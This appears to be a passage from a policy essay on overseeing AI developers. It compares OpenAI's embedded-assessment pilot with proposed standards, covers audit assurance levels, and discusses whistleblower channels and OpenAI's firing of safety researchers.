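OpenAI announced its pilot on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. It chose Apollo Research, METR and Transluce, which evaluate AI models, and Goodfire, which studies their internal workings. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's own alignment tests. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a longer assignment, and enough of its terms are public to compare them with the proposals.

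| | What Charnock and colleagues recommend | What OpenAI agreed with Apollo |
|---|---|---|
| Duration | Continuous | Six people for four months |
| Systems | The same access as comparable employees | Selected models, training data, test results and monitoring systems |
| Staff | Interviews and internal messaging | Conversations with approved staff |
| Redactions | Narrow, with a statement of whether they matter | Confidential information, but not a finding just because it is unfavourable; Apollo can explain the effect |
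| Reports | At least every three months | Two |

The terms on redaction are good, but the terms on access to staff are the weakest. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told NPR that none of the assessors could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). If an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before discussing anything of substance. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to more people, that no standards yet exist for such assessments, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

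Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the pilot because OpenAI ran it voluntarily, but he concluded that it falls short of Altman's promise. That seems right, though the shortfall is weaker evidence of bad faith than it looks. Slack channels mix safety matters with personal information and unrelated secrets, so a sincere company might also hesitate to open them. The restriction on employees who approach Apollo is harder to defend, because it discourages the people most likely to have something to report.

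Apollo also can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so publicly and explain how that limits its conclusions. A dozen such refusals on the same subject would be a strong reason to investigate that subject, though a single refusal would mean little.

The four differ in how independent they are. Mowshowitz relays a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned OpenAI down. Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, and Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement resembles contract work. The work may well make the models safer, but an overseer shouldn't count it as outside scrutiny.

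Apollo itself warned in *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) that such evaluations "may not amount to much" if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on decisions. A developer could host an excellent team for years and ignore its findings. The follow-up reports that Charnock and colleagues propose would expose this if evaluators also checked whether the developer made the repairs it promised.

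### Grading how much an audit relies on trust

Two outside reviews can reach the same conclusion but deserve very different amounts of confidence. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, and colleagues define four *AI Assurance Levels* in *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) to show this difference. At the lowest level, auditors examine a particular system for a limited time and depend more on what the company gives them. At the highest, they continuously verify the company's claims, using methods meant to work even if the company is trying to deceive them.

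Brundage and colleagues recommend the first level as a baseline for developers of advanced models and the second as a near-term goal for the leading developers. The highest levels need technical methods that aren't ready yet, so for now even a good audit will depend partly on the developer's honesty. If the level were published, readers could estimate how much.

The checking rule suggests that an overseer should choose among these levels by how much harm a model could do, whatever the developer's reputation. If an overseer raised the level only for developers it distrusted, companies would see an audit as an accusation and fight it. A developer's record could still affect which claims auditors examine first and how severely a regulator punishes a breach.

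### Whistleblower channels

Employees may know about deception that an auditor would take months to find, and a channel for reporting it costs little to run. Suppose the channel costs 1 and catches bad faith only 20% of the time. With a possible loss of 1,000, it is worth running if the chance of bad faith is above 0.5%. The channel is less reliable than the inspection in the earlier example, but it is worth having at an even lower level of suspicion.

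California's SB 53 requires large developers to let certain safety employees report dangers anonymously through an internal process. The company must give the person who made the report monthly updates, and must normally tell its officers and directors about reports every quarter. The protection covers employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents, so an ordinary engineer who finds a problem may not be covered. The European AI Office runs an external channel through which people can report and answer follow-up questions anonymously.

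Embedded evaluators also need protection. They work for another organisation, so California's rules for a developer's employees probably don't cover them, and a confidentiality agreement could prevent the outsiders who know most from reporting serious dangers. Charnock and colleagues want assessment agreements to preserve evaluators' right to report such dangers to the authorities, and to protect them from retaliation by the developer or their own employer.

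Legal protection may not be enough if staff expect to lose their jobs anyway. In October 2026 OpenAI fired three safety researchers for what it called a "breach of trust" (ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). The researchers, who had been involved in the Hugging Face investigation (Forlini, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, 2026), accused the company of putting corporate interests ahead of safety. They also said their dismissal would make other safety staff afraid to raise concerns. OpenAI responded to that claim in CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*.

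Reprisals against diligent investigators are among the more reliable signs of bad faith, but a company can have a proper reason to fire someone who works on safety. An overseer would want to know what breach the researchers were dismissed for, whether OpenAI had dismissed other employees for the same thing, and whether the researchers had raised concerns before the company began investigating them.

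The effect on remaining staff matters whatever the answer. If a developer's reporting channel receives no reports for six months, its employees may have no concerns or may be too frightened to use it. Embedded evaluators could find out by asking safety staff in private, but OpenAI lets Apollo speak freely only to people it has approved.
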